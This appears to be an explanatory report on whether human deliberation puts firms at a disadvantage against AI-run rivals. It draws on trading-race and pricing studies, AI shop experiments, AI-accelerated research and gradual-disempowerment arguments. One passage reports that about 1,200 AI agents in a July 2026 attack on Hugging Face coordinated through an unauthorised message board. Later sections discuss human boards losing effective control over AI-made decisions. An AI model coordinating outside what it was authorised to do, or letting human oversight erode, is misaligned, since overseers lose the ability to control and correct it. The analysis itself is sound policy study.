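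These races are hard to study because ordinary market records leave out the losers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies to traders who failed. Aquilina and O'Neill worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, which had the legal power to request the data. The record covers 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015 and contains about 2.2 billion messages about shares in the 350 largest listed companies. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two traders went after the same offer at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

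Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in those shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Speed matters far more in these races than it did in the meta-analysis of executives, where it was associated with about 4% of the variation in performance.

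But the average race was worth only about £2, and just one in ten was worth more than about £7. In about a fifth of the races, the price had moved against the winner one second later, leaving a loss. The prizes add up because there are so many races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of about £60 million a year in Britain and, by a rougher extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

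The six most successful firms won 82% of the races and also made 87% of the losing attempts. A trader whose buy order arrives too late usually loses only the chance of a profit, so a fast firm can afford to fail often. Firms lose money when others accept their stale offers. The top six made about 80% of the trades at stale prices but had posted only 42% of the offers taken in those trades. Much of the money therefore went from slower firms to faster ones.

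Whether that is a decisive disadvantage depends on what the slower firm is trying to do. A firm that had a human approve each trade would have no chance of winning these races. For investors in general, the races work like a tax of about 0.005% on the value of their trades, or 50p on £10,000. A pension fund that means to hold its shares for twenty years can spend a month choosing them with little disadvantage.

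The reward for speed also comes from the exchange's rules. Under a system called frequent batch auctions, an exchange could collect orders over a short interval and then fill those with the best prices. Traders would then usually gain nothing by sending a message that arrived ten millionths of a second sooner. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading at short notice by 17%.

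### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

Some online retailers use software that changes prices more often than their rivals can and responds automatically when a rival changes a price. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied how this affects competition. They recorded about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American retailers between April 2018 and October 2019.

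| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Average price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | – |
| B | Within an hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher |

The slower retailers charged more, and the two fastest reacted to the slower ones' price changes. When D changed the price of a medicine early on a Sunday, A made about 13% more price changes to that medicine than usual over the next three days, and B made about 34% more.

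Brown and MacKay explain the pattern with a model in which the slow firm effectively has to announce its price first. As in the game where Tarnell announced its price before Vessby did, the first mover charges more and earns less than its rival, so the faster firm's advantage comes from moving second.

In their simplest example, two firms have no costs, and each one's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price.

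| | Slower firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's price | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faster firm can react halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Faster firm can react at once | 1.50 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.5625 |

The slower firm earns less than its rival but more than it would if they were equally fast. If it bought software that could change prices just as often, both firms would go back to earning 1. In the middle case, it would therefore be better off staying slow even if the upgrade were free. Customers pay for both firms' gains through higher prices. The faster firm in the last row earns 39% more than the slower one, and the model doesn't cover the possible effects of spending that extra money on expansion.

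The study used observed prices but estimated profits with a model. Retailer A may have charged less for reasons unrelated to its software, such as having different customers. Brown and MacKay checked one other explanation and found that shipping and distribution costs didn't explain most of the price differences. When they fitted a larger version of the model to the five retailers, it implied that average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously.

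The fast retailers could change a price within the hour, but they took up to about three days to respond to D, perhaps because collecting and processing rivals' prices takes time. A person could easily reprice one packet of tablets in three days. Software has a larger advantage when a retailer has to reprice thousands of products.

Automatic responses can also compound a mistake. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices for the same book. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other always charged 1.270589 times the first one's, so each round of responses raised the price by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million after about 52 rounds. The actual book's price reached nearly $24 million. Either seller could have prevented this by setting a price limit or checking the website daily.

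### What trading and pricing have in common

A share trader or a retailer makes the same kind of choice over and over, so it can test a rule and correct it. The choices are narrow. A trading program decides whether to buy, sell or cancel, and at what price, but not what business its owner should be in. The computer that makes the decision also carries it out almost instantly. The result is known quickly too, as the winner of a trading race can compare its price with the market price a second later, and a retailer can count its sales within days.

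Each of these features increases the disadvantage of human deliberation. When a firm can carry out a decision instantly, deliberation takes up nearly all of the time, and in that case Tarnell's disadvantage grew without limit. When the payoff is already clear, a firm that waits learns little. When the choice is narrow, a human reviewer can add little that the firm couldn't have written into the program.

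Deciding whether to make a translating hearing aid has none of these features. Tarnell may face the choice once in a decade, the options include products nobody has thought of yet, the work takes nineteen months, and the board won't know whether customers want the aid until it goes on sale.

People at firms in these markets still deliberate about strategy, including which shares to trade, whether to pay for a faster link between exchanges and what goal to set for the pricing software. A retailer can spend six months designing a rule that then sets prices every hour. Neither study measured how long firms spent on these decisions, so the results can't show whether the winning firms chose their strategies quickly.

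### An AI at the head of a simulated car company

Trials that give an AI the strategist's job are more recent and much smaller. Between February and July 2024, Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues had 344 people run a simulated car company. The players were university students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. Players tried to maximise the company's market value and last as long as possible before a virtual board fired them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) summarises the experiment, and The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) reprints the team's Harvard Business Review article about it.

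The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and compared it with the two best students and two of the executives. GPT-4o did better on almost every measure, including market share and profit. It designed appealing cars, kept costs down and responded well to the market. But the virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the students.

The difference came from shocks modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic, in which demand collapsed and supplies ran short. The students had avoided rigid contracts, kept inventories low and grown cautiously. After its early successes, GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could, which left it exposed to the shocks. The bank executives made the same mistake, and the board fired both them and GPT-4o sooner than the students.

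The quality of GPT-4o's choices, not its speed, explains both the market share it won and the loss of its job, because a year in the game lasted one round however quickly the player decided. If it could have played faster than its competitors, it would probably have reached the shock sooner with the same contracts.

The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4o. If surviving a shock takes some luck, the two best students out of a large group were probably lucky as well as skilled, while nobody chose GPT-4o for its results in the game. With only four people in the comparison, one or two lucky games could greatly affect the result. Mudassir's company, Strategize.inc, built the game and sells related services, so he had an incentive to find AI useful to executives. The model is now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how a 2026 system would handle a shock. It does show that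 a strategist can lead on profit for years and still struggle to stay in business.

### Shops with AI managers

*Project Vend* describes a small shop that one of Anthropic's AI models ran as a real business in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that had already developed Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run a simulated vending machine business. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

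The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had quoted prices without researching them. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. After one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

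Claudius could reply to a customer much faster than a human shopkeeper could research a price, but even faster replies would only have produced more bad sales. It lost money through poor judgement, which Anthropic attributes partly to missing tools and partly to the model's training to be helpful.

*Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius did better. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions, and added tools for tracking customers and showing what each item had cost. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each one helped. But Anthropic thinks one of the most effective was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers usually got higher prices and longer delivery estimates, but the shop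 was more likely to meet those estimates.

The shop therefore did better when its manager deliberated more. This doesn't favour human deliberation in particular, because an AI can probably do such a check in minutes. The result fits Dwarkesh Patel's idea that an AI executive's advantage would be thinking more in less time, but it fits less well with the idea that a firm gains by removing steps between noticing an opportunity and acting on it.

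Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

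Patel's hope of copying a good AI executive many times has the same difficulty. Suppose a shopkeeper proposes 100 deals, ten of them bad. If a reviewer misses one bad deal in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to the shopkeeper's, it will let one bad deal through. But a reviewer that misjudges exactly the same deals as the shopkeeper will let all ten through, and adding more copies of that reviewer won't catch any of them.

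In one case, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were both ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan. The human check took very little time and kept the business from breaking the law.

Claudius's business wasn't strictly AI-run, because Claudius had to go through a person before buying anything. Its customers were also unusual, since many were colleagues who enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic concluded that its AI agents still needed a lot of human support.

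Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna acts in effect as chief executive and chooses the products and prices. It has made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

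Early accounts of the shop's finances conflict. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU. But Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying Luna was already making a profit. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* puts total revenue at only $2,000, which could hardly have covered rent and wages. Backlund may have meant that the shop was selling goods for more than they cost.

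Here too, the reported problems are matters of judgement, and ordering candles quickly doesn't make customers buy them sooner. But these reports date from the shop's first weeks, and most new businesses lose money at first, including those in the PIMS data. No human manager ran the same shop with the same budget, so even a full set of accounts wouldn't show whether Luna did better than a person would have.

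AI has done better in a test of a single strategic skill, forecasting which new ventures will succeed. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study in which Aticus Peterson, Felipe Csaszar and Daniel Wilde compared forecasts by AI models and experienced people. The forecasts came before anyone knew the results, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers from their training data. The best models were significantly more accurate than the people.

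This is evidence that AI can make better strategic judgements, but it isn't evidence about speed, because an accurate forecast would have beaten an inaccurate one even if it had taken a month. A company could also benefit without becoming AI-run. Tarnell's board, for example, could get its market forecast from an AI and still make the decision itself.

Some organisations have gone a little further than asking AI for advice. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones*. Giving an AI one vote doesn't necessarily make a board faster, because the other directors still have to discuss the question and vote.

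### When faster work doesn't become faster results

Backlund said Luna "can do all of those tasks individually", but suspected that making a profit might need something more strategic. Software companies have a similar problem on a larger scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

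For example, suppose a release takes 100 days, 36 of them for coding. A 180% increase makes programmers 2.8 times as fast, which cuts coding to about 13 days and the whole release to about 77. The company can then make 30% more releases a year. Even if coding took no time, the other 64 days would limit the increase in releases to 56%.

The claim about slow deliberation depends partly on what fills those 64 days. If a company spends 20 of them waiting for managers' approval, skipping approval could let it release software every 57 days, or 76% more often than at the start. If testing and waiting for customers' reactions fill the time instead, skipping approval would gain almost nothing. The figures for coding and releases don't show which is the case. They also don't show whether the extra code was worth releasing or whether each release simply became larger. Downloads didn't keep up, so more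 frequent releases didn't necessarily win more users.

Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, offer one possible reason why AI's economic effects have been modest compared with its progress on tests. They distinguish a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty. A task is technically difficult if it is hard even for someone with all the information and authority it requires, and organisationally difficult if other people hold the information or authority, or must do some of the work.

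In one example, two companies merge, and someone in human resources has to work out the date from which each employee's service counts. The calculation is trivial, but the rules may be spread across a handbook and the merger agreement. An outside consultant and a benefits administrator may know other parts of the answer, and some former employees may have to supply dates. The sources may contradict each other, and some information may be confidential. An AI that did the calculation a thousand times faster would finish the task at nearly the same time as a person.

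Most tests of AI leave out such difficulties. Barres and colleagues checked whether the tasks in 522 prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) included any of six organisational features: dependence on other people's work, scattered information, divided authority, timing constraints, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the task. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) claimed to include any, and about half of those included only one. The share has risen from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026.

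High scores on the other benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an AI could run a company, though the lack of a test doesn't mean that AI would fail it. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents can coordinate impressively. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. The count of benchmarks is also limited because an AI model classified them. The model had to support each feature it found with a quotation, but this couldn't catch features it had missed. Barres and Barton work for Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human experts, so they may benefit if developers decide they need more realistic tests.

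The paper doesn't measure how much organisational difficulty slows companies, or how much of that delay an AI-run company would avoid. If AI agents held all of a company's records and could approve one another's work, searching the handbook and the merger agreement might take seconds. The company would still have to wait for the consultant and the former employees to reply.

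## Whether the evidence carries over to AI-run rivals

What an AI-run rival gains by skipping human approval depends on how long everything else takes, and AI is shortening that too.

### How much of the delay is deliberation

If a strategic move takes 18 months, including one month of human deliberation, a rival that skips the deliberation finishes in 17 months, about 6% sooner. If AI does the other work ten times faster for both firms, the rival finishes in 1.7 months and the human-run firm in 2.7. Deliberation then takes up 37% of the human-run firm's time.

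| Speed of the other work | Human-run firm | AI-run rival | Deliberation's share of the human-run firm's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 18 months | 17 months | 6% |
| Twice as fast | 9.5 months | 8.5 months | 11% |
| Ten times as fast | 2.7 months | 1.7 months | 37% |
| A hundred times as fast | 1.17 months | 0.17 months | 85% |

Sceptics can fairly say that deliberation is a small part of most strategic moves today, but its share grows as the rest of the work speeds up.

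AI developers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, so their experience gives some idea of which row applies. Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the company as a whole is improving its models only about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Software companies saw a similar gap, with coding speeding up more than releases.

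The gains are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. For now, the second row of the table probably describes a whole organisation better than the third.

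Some of the 17 months won't shrink, as with Tarnell's regulator. If regulators, suppliers and customers account for five of them, the tenfold case takes 7.2 months, and deliberation is 14% of that. Even if the other 12 months shrank to nothing, deliberation would take up no more than a sixth of the total.

A board can also deliberate about its next move while its staff carry out the previous one. At ten times the present pace, the staff need 1.7 months per move and the board needs one, so the human-run firm can finish moves as often as its rival, though each of its moves rests on information a month older than the rival's. At a hundred times the present pace, the staff finish in about five days and then wait most of a month for the board. The board can't work ahead in this way if it has to see how one move turns out before choosing the next.

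Faster work also weakens the case for deliberation by reducing the time lost to a failed move. Suppose a move takes 17 months of work, an extra month of deliberation raises its chance of success from 60% to 90%, and a firm whose move fails starts again. The firm that deliberates needs 20 months on average to succeed, and the one that doesn't needs about 28. If the other work becomes ten times faster but deliberation still takes a month, the averages fall to 3 months and 2.8. The firm that skips deliberation is now slightly ahead, though its moves fail four times as often. This result holds only if failure does no harm beyond the lost time. A company that can't survive a failed launch doesn't get a second attempt, and neither does a government that has started a war.

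### Whether a month's delay grows

Suppose two AI developers each double the capability of their models every four months, and one of them loses a month to deliberation. In a month, capability grows by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, so the other developer is 19% ahead. If both keep growing at the same rate, it will still be 19% ahead in ten years.

The ratio can grow in two ways. The slower developer may lose a month on every doubling, so its capability doubles every five months instead of every four. Or the leader's capability may grow faster because its better models help it build the next ones. In the last column below, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

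| Months since the faster developer began | One delay, steady growth | A delay at every doubling, steady growth | One delay, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 times as capable | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 1.19 | 2.83 | 1.87 |
| 35 | 1.19 | 3.36 | 3.32 |

With accelerating growth, the slower developer follows the same path as its rival, always exactly one month behind. The gap in capability widens because each month brings more progress than the last. The calculation gives infinite capability at 40 months, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

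The middle column does not depend on feedback. Any organisation that deliberates afresh at every step, and can't do other work while it deliberates, will fall steadily further behind. After a single delay, though, the ratio widens only if growth accelerates.

That kind of feedback doesn't obviously apply to Tarnell. If Tarnell and an AI-run rival buy AI from the same developer, their AI improves at the same rate, regardless of which company is ahead in hearing aids. The rival's lead would compound only if it turned its extra profit or experience into better products faster than Tarnell could, as Samsung did with memory chips.

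### What AI developers have measured

For the developers themselves, the feedback exists, but nobody is sure how strong it is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when it would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens if

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

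Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Because it has roughly tripled each year, as has research effort, they put the return to research at about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for comparing models across many tests. The last of the three quantities is about 6.5, the number of ECI points gained by making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

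Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is probably rising.

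On these numbers, the feedback would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), writing that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger. But the threshold depends heavily on the return to research. Chan and colleagues used a range of 1.2 to 1.9 rather than 1, which would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13% a point. The 9% estimate would just pass with a return of 1.9 but fall well short with 1.2.

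METR's newer evidence comes from eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that figure very uncertain. Whatever the cause, Anthropic now loses about as much progress in a month of deliberation as it used to lose in two.

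The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

A doubled pace doesn't prove that the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, using a ratio modelled on the reproduction number of a disease. When the ratio is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be fast while the ratio is below 1, and the ratio can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Some of the recent speed-up may also come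 from a one-time shift of computing towards AI coding. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which can't continue because a share can't exceed 100%.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in software, mathematics and other work with easily checked answers than in messier fields. An AI could get rapidly better at optimising code without getting better at choosing which hearing aid to make.

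None of this shows that a leading developer increases its lead, which would require it to accelerate more than its competitors. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included every developer's models. That might mean Anthropic has accelerated more than the others, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

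Revenue can also create feedback, since a developer with more sales can buy more chips and train better models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated in May that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. OpenAI had started with larger sales, so this feedback didn't protect the leader. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers fund most of their spending with investors' money, so a follower can keep up if investors believe in it.

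Secrecy may protect a lead better. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly because publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap". If he is right, rivals could copy the methods once they knew them, so how long Anthropic's lead lasts depends partly on how well it keeps them secret. In manufacturing, such details typically leaked within a year.

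The more AI speeds up AI research, the larger the share of each development cycle a fixed period of checking takes up. A month of safety testing for each model is a quarter of a four-month cycle but half of a two-month one. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez worries about this problem in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Anthropic has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it judged that its models hadn't reached that point. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

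### Rivals faster than any in the record

People who expect slow firms to lose can reasonably object that most of the historical evidence includes no AI-run companies. Studies of people who took weeks or months to decide can't show what a rival would gain by deciding in an afternoon.

The gain from acting faster could be enormous, as it is in share trading, or almost nothing. A firm that answers its regulator's letter in a minute instead of a day gains nothing if the regulator opens its post only once a week.

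The evidence on entry order carries over better than the evidence on executives. If a rival reaches the shops four months before Tarnell, it has the same head start whether it skipped deliberation or began work four months sooner. Customers have no reason to treat the two cases differently, and Tarnell can copy the product equally well in either. The main gap in this evidence is that the pioneers studied were usually early in one market, whereas an AI-run rival might be early in every market it enters and with every new version of its products.

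Defenders of the claim can also argue that market entry is the wrong thing to study, because an AI-run firm would win through thousands of small decisions. Suppose each improvement lets a company produce 0.05% more with the same resources, and the rival makes 200 improvements a year while Tarnell makes 20. After one year the rival produces only about 9% more than Tarnell, but after ten years it produces about two and a half times as much.

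This example assumes that the two-thousandth improvement is as easy to find as the first, which is unlikely. Tarnell can also let AI make most of these decisions without becoming AI-run, because its board doesn't need to approve every price change or delivery route. It can then make 200 improvements a year too.

But small decisions can add up to a strategy. If Tarnell's AI keeps choosing the cheapest suppliers, dropping models that sell slowly and hiring people who are good at cutting costs, Tarnell may become a maker of cheap hearing aids within three years. The board would still have authority over strategy, but it would never have voted on this change.

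Critics of the claim reply that human-led firms can also use AI to analyse their options and copy rivals. METR's researchers learned that Anthropic's staff, for example, mostly use AI as an assistant and that people remain in control of the research, so the company doubled its pace without handing over its strategy to AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. However, METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

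The critics can also point out that fast-changing markets have tended to favour followers. Imitators already arrive much sooner than they did a century ago, and if AI speeds them up further, an early mover will have less time to profit from its lead.

But a follower has to make decisions too. Vessby needed nine months to bring out its own translating aid. If AI made that work ten times faster, it would take 27 days, and four months of deliberation would be more than four fifths of Vessby's total delay. Human-led firms can rely on following only if they do most of their deliberating before the rival moves. States have somewhat more time to deliberate, at least in the cyber conflicts that Lohn studied, where strategy moves more slowly than tactics.

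### Quality, cost and scale

Many warnings about slow deliberation combine speed with advantages that AI-run firms would keep even if a law made them wait a month before carrying out each strategic decision. If they still beat human-run firms under that law, speed wouldn't be the reason. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to make "better and faster decisions" about investment and supply chains, and argue that companies with strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. They also point out that a firm can copy an AI and run it day and night, and that employers of people face wage rules and payroll taxes that don't apply to AI.

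If AI-run rivals made better decisions, that would be the hardest of their advantages for a human board to match. Suppose Tarnell faces 100 yes-or-no choices, of which its AI would get 70 right and its board 60. They disagree on 30, and the AI is right on 20 of those and the board on 10. If the board always follows its own judgement, Tarnell makes ten more mistakes than if it left every choice to the AI, however quickly the board decides. The board improves on the AI's results only if it overrules the AI mainly in the ten disagreements where the AI is wrong. So far, the evidence that AI makes better strategic choices is mixed, since the same model that led a simulated car company to high profits was also fired when demand collapsed.

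An AI-run rival with lower costs could ruin Tarnell even if its decisions were no better. Say a hearing aid costs Tarnell $600 to make and sell, half of which is workers' pay. A rival that replaces its workers with AI at a tenth of the cost spends $330. It can profitably charge $400, a price at which Tarnell would lose $200 on every aid. Faster deliberation wouldn't help Tarnell, but it could replace its workers too and keep its board. If the directors cost $2 million a year and Tarnell sells 100,000 aids a year, they add $20 to the cost of each one. That might be hard on the workers, but it would leave people in charge of the company's strategy.

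Scale makes supervision harder. If a company makes 10,000 decisions a year and its board can properly examine 100, the board sees 1% of them. It can choose the most important ones, or set rules for the rest, but it has to trust somebody else to tell it which ones those are. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour on that scale.

These advantages might push people out of decision-making even if the market did not reward being first, but it is unclear how strongly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and states would compete so fiercely that they lost control of their own future. It argues that they are few enough to make a deal and that reliable AI could warn them where they were heading, though it acknowledges that this would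 be harder with about 20 leading developers and several rival blocs.

The notes also argue that a company's owners can hand over every decision and still keep the profits. Tarnell's shareholders might do very well if an AI ran the company, provided it pursued their interests. In that case, human-run firms could disappear without their owners losing much, although people who own no shares would have less influence.

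### How belief alone can lead to delegation

A company's directors can't know how much they would lose by deliberating, so they act on what they believe. Suppose Tarnell's directors would pay $5 million a year to avoid the risks of handing strategy to AI, and believe Tarnell will lose $20 million a year if Vessby hands over its strategy and they don't. Then it makes sense for them to delegate as soon as they think there is more than a 25% chance that Vessby will.

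Suppose the true loss would be only $2 million. Tarnell would then be better off deliberating whatever Vessby did, and so would Vessby if its directors are in the same position. But if both boards believe the higher figure and each expects the other to delegate, both will delegate. With no firm still deliberating, nobody can observe how small the loss would have been. Tarnell's directors will probably credit the AI if the firm later does well, and may conclude that they delegated too late if it does badly.

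A mistaken belief can also become true because people act on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skills it needs. They are writing about work in general, but the idea applies to strategy too. If Tarnell stops training young managers because it expects AI to run the company, then in 15 years it may have no one who can deliberate well, and delegating will be the better choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

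Investors can have a similar effect. If they believe AI-run companies will win, they will lend to them at lower rates, which is itself an advantage. The shares of BCG's imaginary insurer fell long before its new competitor could have taken many customers.

Secrecy makes such beliefs harder to correct, because AI developers often haven't released their best models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. Rivals can therefore underestimate a developer as well as fear the worst.

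Believing that speed matters doesn't always make people go faster. In September, while METR was still examining Anthropic's data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading developers to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A developer that fears being overtaken has less reason to hurry if its rivals slow down too, but it needs a way to check that they have.
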